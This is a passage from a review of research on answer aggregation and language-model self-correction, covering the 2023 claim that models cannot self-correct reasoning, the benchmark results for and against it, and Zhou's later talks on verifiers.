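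Ready-made embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, can do a similar job. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) grouped answers by their embeddings and returned the most central answer of the largest group. On HumanEval with 64 samples, this beat USC by 2.2 points with Llama 3.1 8B and by 4.0 with Qwen3 8B. On news summaries, USC scored lower than a random pick with both models. On a set of 500 MATH problems, USC did about as well as the embedding method at eight samples, and slightly better with Qwen3. But USC ran out of context beyond 8 or 16 samples, while the embedding method could use 256.

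Agreement among samples can also guide training. As a baseline, *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) used USC's choice as the reward signal for free-form tasks that had no reference answers. This reward is easy to obtain, but it also reinforces any mistake that most samples share.

### Writing a new answer from the samples

A model that has several attempts in its prompt can write a new answer instead of choosing one. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this with three samples in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*. They compared it with a close variant of USC, in which the model was asked to consider the samples' consistency and give the number of a correct one. With GPT-4o mini, writing a new answer scored 78.3% on MATH against 76.8% for choosing, and 42.2% against 38.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science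 questions. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow open-ended instructions, the win rate over a stronger model was 55.9% for writing a new answer and 50.2% for choosing.

The advantage was greatest when only one of the three samples was correct. The model sometimes even succeeded when all three were wrong.

In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to read five solutions and produce a final answer. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 56.1% on five math benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for a vote and 43.8% for USC with a 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison with USC is unfair because Qi and colleagues had the untrained 7-billion-parameter model write a final answer instead of choosing a solution by its number. That model scored 75.0% on GSM8K, where a single sample scored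 89.0%, so it must often have turned correct solutions into wrong answers. The margin over the vote is more informative. Outside math the trained model gained less, and on TruthfulQA it gained very little over a vote.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model to recover correct answers that are in the minority. Their training data combined problems on which the majority was wrong with a smaller number on which it was right. Training on only one kind would have taught the model either to always distrust the majority or to always follow it, and in their tests the mixture worked much better than only the problems on which the majority was wrong. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a single solution from a small Qwen model was right 35.7% of the time. A vote among eight solutions scored 45.9%, the same model combining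 the eight without further training scored 44.9%, and the trained model scored 50.0%. An oracle would have scored 61.4%, so the trained model closed more than half of the gap between a single solution and the oracle, while the vote closed two fifths. The researchers did not test USC.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also trains the first step, using one model to write the candidate solutions and combine them. The method rewards the final answer only if it is correct, but it rewards a set of candidates if any of them is correct, which encourages the model to try different approaches.

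## Why Zhou doubted that models can correct their own reasoning

A model can compare several of its own answers, but when it reviews a single answer it has only its own judgement to rely on. By 2023, several research groups had reported that such reviews improved reasoning. Huang, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the gains came from flaws in the experiments. They tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without external feedback and so must judge for itself whether the answer was right.

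### Asking a model to find its own mistakes

The procedure uses three prompts. The model answers a question, receives an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answers again using the problems it listed. A second round repeats the last two steps, for a total of five model calls.

Asking a model to review its own answer sometimes works. In one example, Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests, then also multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, and got $18. When it reviewed this answer, it found the double counting and corrected the total to $24. In another example, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When asked to find problems with that answer, it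 reported a mistake that did not exist and ended with a wrong answer.

The earlier papers had used an oracle, which stopped the revision as soon as the answer matched the answer key. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the oracle. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

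| Model and benchmark | First answer | Oracle, up to two rounds | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
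| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Models that corrected themselves without help always scored lower than they had with their first answers, but some of the drops were small. All models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per benchmark, so GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is a difference of 13 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's final loss on GSM8K is a difference of three. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues noted that the wrong options in that benchmark often seem somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems can push it toward one of them.

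The oracle's gains on CommonSenseQA are also less impressive than they look. If a model is told its answer is wrong and guesses randomly among the four remaining options, it will find the right one within two guesses half the time. Such guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved with the oracle, and GPT-4's to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it achieved.

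### When revision pays

Huang and colleagues blamed the losses on the models' poor judgement of their own answers. They argued that a revision can fix a wrong answer or make a right one wrong. To improve accuracy overall, a model has to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and on reasoning tasks the models of 2023 could not do this well enough. A request for a review adds no facts about the question, so it cannot make up for this, and it may even bias the model against a good answer.

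A short calculation illustrates how demanding the requirement is. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-p)\,f - p\,b$$

Accuracy rises only if the fixing rate divided by the breaking rate, *f*/*b*, is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the initial accuracy. On GSM8K, *p* is 0.759 for GPT-3.5, so the fixing rate must be just over three times the breaking rate. For GPT-4, *p* is 0.955, and the fixing rate must be over 21 times the breaking rate. Out of 1,000 answers from GPT-4, about 955 would be right and 45 wrong. If the model broke 5% of the right ones, it would lose about 48 answers, more than the 45 it could gain by fixing every mistake.

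An oracle sets *b* to zero, so accuracy cannot fall however poor the model's judgement is. Results with an oracle are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can correct itself. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) later proposed separate measures for keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones.

The weakest part of the argument is the idea that a model gains nothing by reviewing its answer. Huang and colleagues suggested that with a good prompt, a well-aligned model's first response should "already be optimal relative to the prompt" and the decoding method. But greedy decoding can miss an answer the model can reach, and Zhou's work on chain of thought shows that writing more intermediate text can let a model solve problems it otherwise could not. A review also adds text, so it could help in principle, though only experiments can show whether it does.

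### Comparisons at equal cost

Reviewing an answer takes extra calls to the model, which could instead be used to sample new answers. Huang and colleagues compared these two uses for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They reran a published version of the method with three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K instead of the original 100 problems.

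A single answer scored 76.7%. Two rounds of debate, which required nine responses, raised the score to 83.0%. A plain vote over nine independent responses did better, at 88.2%, and a vote over only three reached 82.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate works as a kind of self-consistency in which the models settle on an answer by discussion instead of by counting.

They also found a case where the first prompt was too vague. In CommonGen-Hard, a model must write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and its score is the share it includes. The published prompt for the first attempt did not clearly instruct the model to include all of them, but the feedback prompt instructed it to look for missing ones. In their rerun, self-correction raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added an instruction to include all the concepts to the first prompt, the model reached 81.8% in a single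 call. Applying the original self-correction procedure to these better first attempts lowered coverage to 75.1% and took seven calls. The earlier gain therefore came at least partly from telling the model to include every concept.

### Unit tests and the oracle objection

Huang and colleagues argued that the objection to oracles does not apply to self-debugging with unit tests, even though that method also stops when an outside check shows that the answer is correct. The difference is whether a user would have the information. Someone who already has the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't need a model to solve it, but a programmer can often specify what a program should do without having written it. Huang and colleagues called the code executor a "perfect verifier" when tests clearly specify the intended behavior.

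This is a good defense of self-debugging as a practical method, though "perfect" overstates what tests can establish. The objection also still partly applies to the TransCoder experiment, which used the same tests to stop the revision and to determine the score. That design guaranteed a measured breaking rate of zero, as an oracle does.

Codex improved on MBPP without running any code, which suggests that the October paper's result depends on the task. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, since the October paper tested question answering and arithmetic. An MBPP prompt includes a test, which gives the model something definite to check its program against even if nobody runs the code.

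Huang and colleagues accepted earlier evidence that models can revise their answers to change the style or make them safer. They argued that a model can usually recognize an inappropriate response, even though it may struggle to spot an error in its own reasoning.

### Better prompts, and training

The most direct reply came from Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. They blamed the 2023 losses on a sampling temperature above zero, which made the model's assessment of its answer more random, and on prompts that hinted at a mistake. They tested four models on six benchmarks with the temperature set to zero and with prompts that avoided phrases such as "find problems" and even the words "correct" and "incorrect".

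GPT-4 Turbo's average accuracy fell from 89.09% to 80.52% with the 2023 prompts but rose to 89.65% with the neutral ones. With the neutral prompts, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral gained an average of 0.9 to 1.1 points. So the wording caused much of the damage, but changing it produced little improvement over the original answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 gained 0.3 points from the review, which took two extra calls. In the 2023 experiments, a vote over three responses from another version of GPT-3.5 had gained 5.8 points.

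Liu and colleagues also reported much larger gains for some Qwen 2.5 models. The 14-billion-parameter version's score on GSM8K rose from 74.5% to 88.6%. But its first answers scored lower than those of the 3-billion-parameter version (85.2%), which is strange for a larger model in the same family. The second pass may have fixed something other than reasoning, such as the format of the answers.

Temperature and loaded prompts don't explain all the 2023 results either. Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, with prompts that allowed that the answer might be correct. With the mildest prompt, GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a percentage point on GSM8K, but Llama 2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds of self-correction.

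Training has achieved more than rewording. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents SCoRe, a method that rewards a model during training for reaching the correct answer on its second attempt. On MATH, the second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first, with no feedback in between. The trained model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model, while the rate at which right answers became wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone, as one would expect from the formula. The method still depends on external feedback, because the training uses an answer key.

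### Can reasoning models catch their own errors?

Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought in which they often question a step and try another. This is also self-correction without external feedback, but it happens before the final answer. The 2023 setup is now less representative because a reasoning model may already have checked its first answer several times.

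In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) investigated why ordinary models rarely correct their own mistakes. He planted the same mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, in either the user's message or the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the mistake was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of this gap. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct these mistakes but did not use it.

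Tsui traced the problem to training data. In the ordinary instruction data he examined, a typical example contained no words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections written by reasoning models, a typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the gap by 76%.

But models may catch planted mistakes more easily than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the errors they missed may reflect a lack of knowledge, which a reminder to check can't fix. This low detection rate fits the 2023 diagnosis better than the headline figure does.

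Reasoning models also recover from only some of their mistakes. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two small models a nearly complete solution to a competition problem as their first reasoning step. When the answer in that step was correct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished with the right answer 94.8% of the time. When they changed the answer in that step by 1 or 10, the model still finished with the right one 28.5% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. Liao and colleagues call such models' self-correction "overstated", which is fair, but recovering from more than a quarter of the planted errors without help is still a real ability. In a broader test of eight open reasoning models, a faulty first step lowered accuracy by at most 11.4%.

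### Results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 repeat the basic experiment with newer models, asking each to revise its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest gains on SAT problems, which ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

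On other tasks the strongest models gained little. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.2% to 35.4%, a gain that was not statistically significant. On those questions, revision corrected 16% of the wrong answers but made 27% of the right ones wrong, so accuracy rose only because most of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, revision would have lowered a first score of 50% by more than five points.

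In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models and analyzed the changes with the same formula. Revision lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 models on GSM8K, for 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning, and for 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Zhang also tried five review prompts with 11 models on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, though the neutral one lowered it the least. These results are hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' claim that the ability to self-correct is universal under fair prompts.

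Two of Zhang's results show how much the starting score matters. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the 70B model. The 8B model still gained 25.5 points, because it started at 17.4% and had far more wrong answers to correct than right answers to lose. The 70B model started at 89.3% and lost 1.1 points. Llama 3.1 8B usually scores far above 17.4% on GSM8K, so the second pass may have fixed answers that were merely incomplete or badly formatted.

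Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors.

Many models can now correct their own reasoning, especially after suitable training or on problems where an answer is easy to check, so the unqualified claim that they cannot is out of date. The explanation for the 2023 finding has held up better, since revision still fails where models cannot reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with self-consistency, so their gains do not show that revision is the best use of the extra computation.

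### Zhou's talks on limits and verifiers

In slides from April 2024, Zhou listed three limitations of language models: irrelevant information easily distracts them, the order of premises affects their reasoning, and they "cannot self-correct reasoning yet". To illustrate the third, Zhou quoted the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who argued that people who lack a skill also cannot notice their mistakes in it. Zhou concluded that self-correction needs external feedback and pointed to self-debugging, which gets that feedback from unit tests.

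Chen was still presenting the 2023 finding in January 2025. According to *Lecture 01* (2025), a set of notes on a lecture Chen gave at Berkeley, self-correction without an oracle hurts reasoning, and changing the feedback prompt does not produce significant gains. But *Lecture 01* also says that the best balance between drawing more samples and revising depends on the task and the model, including how well the model can correct itself, so the finding could change as models do.

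By April 2025, Zhou's focus had moved from how models answer to how they are trained. In the Stanford lecture, Zhou described reinforcement learning as a loop in which a model writes solutions, a verifier checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In the slides, Zhou called a reliable verifier "the most crucial" part, ahead of the choice of algorithm. The slides do not discuss whether models can correct themselves. Neither Zhou nor Chen appears to have withdrawn the 2023 claim, and the focus on verifiers is at least consistent with it, because the training signal comes from a check on the answer rather than the model's own assessment of its work.

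A method that depends on a verifier is hard to apply to tasks such as creative writing, which have no single correct answer to check against. Zhou's closing slide named tasks "beyond unique verifiable answers" as the next problem to solve. In the recording, Zhou included everyday programming among the tasks that are hard to verify, and doubted predictions that AI would solve coding within a few years. Zhou argued that competitive programming has a definite result to check, whereas ordinary programmers also care about design, readability and working with other people. At the end of the lecture, Zhou described the models of the time as good coding assistants.
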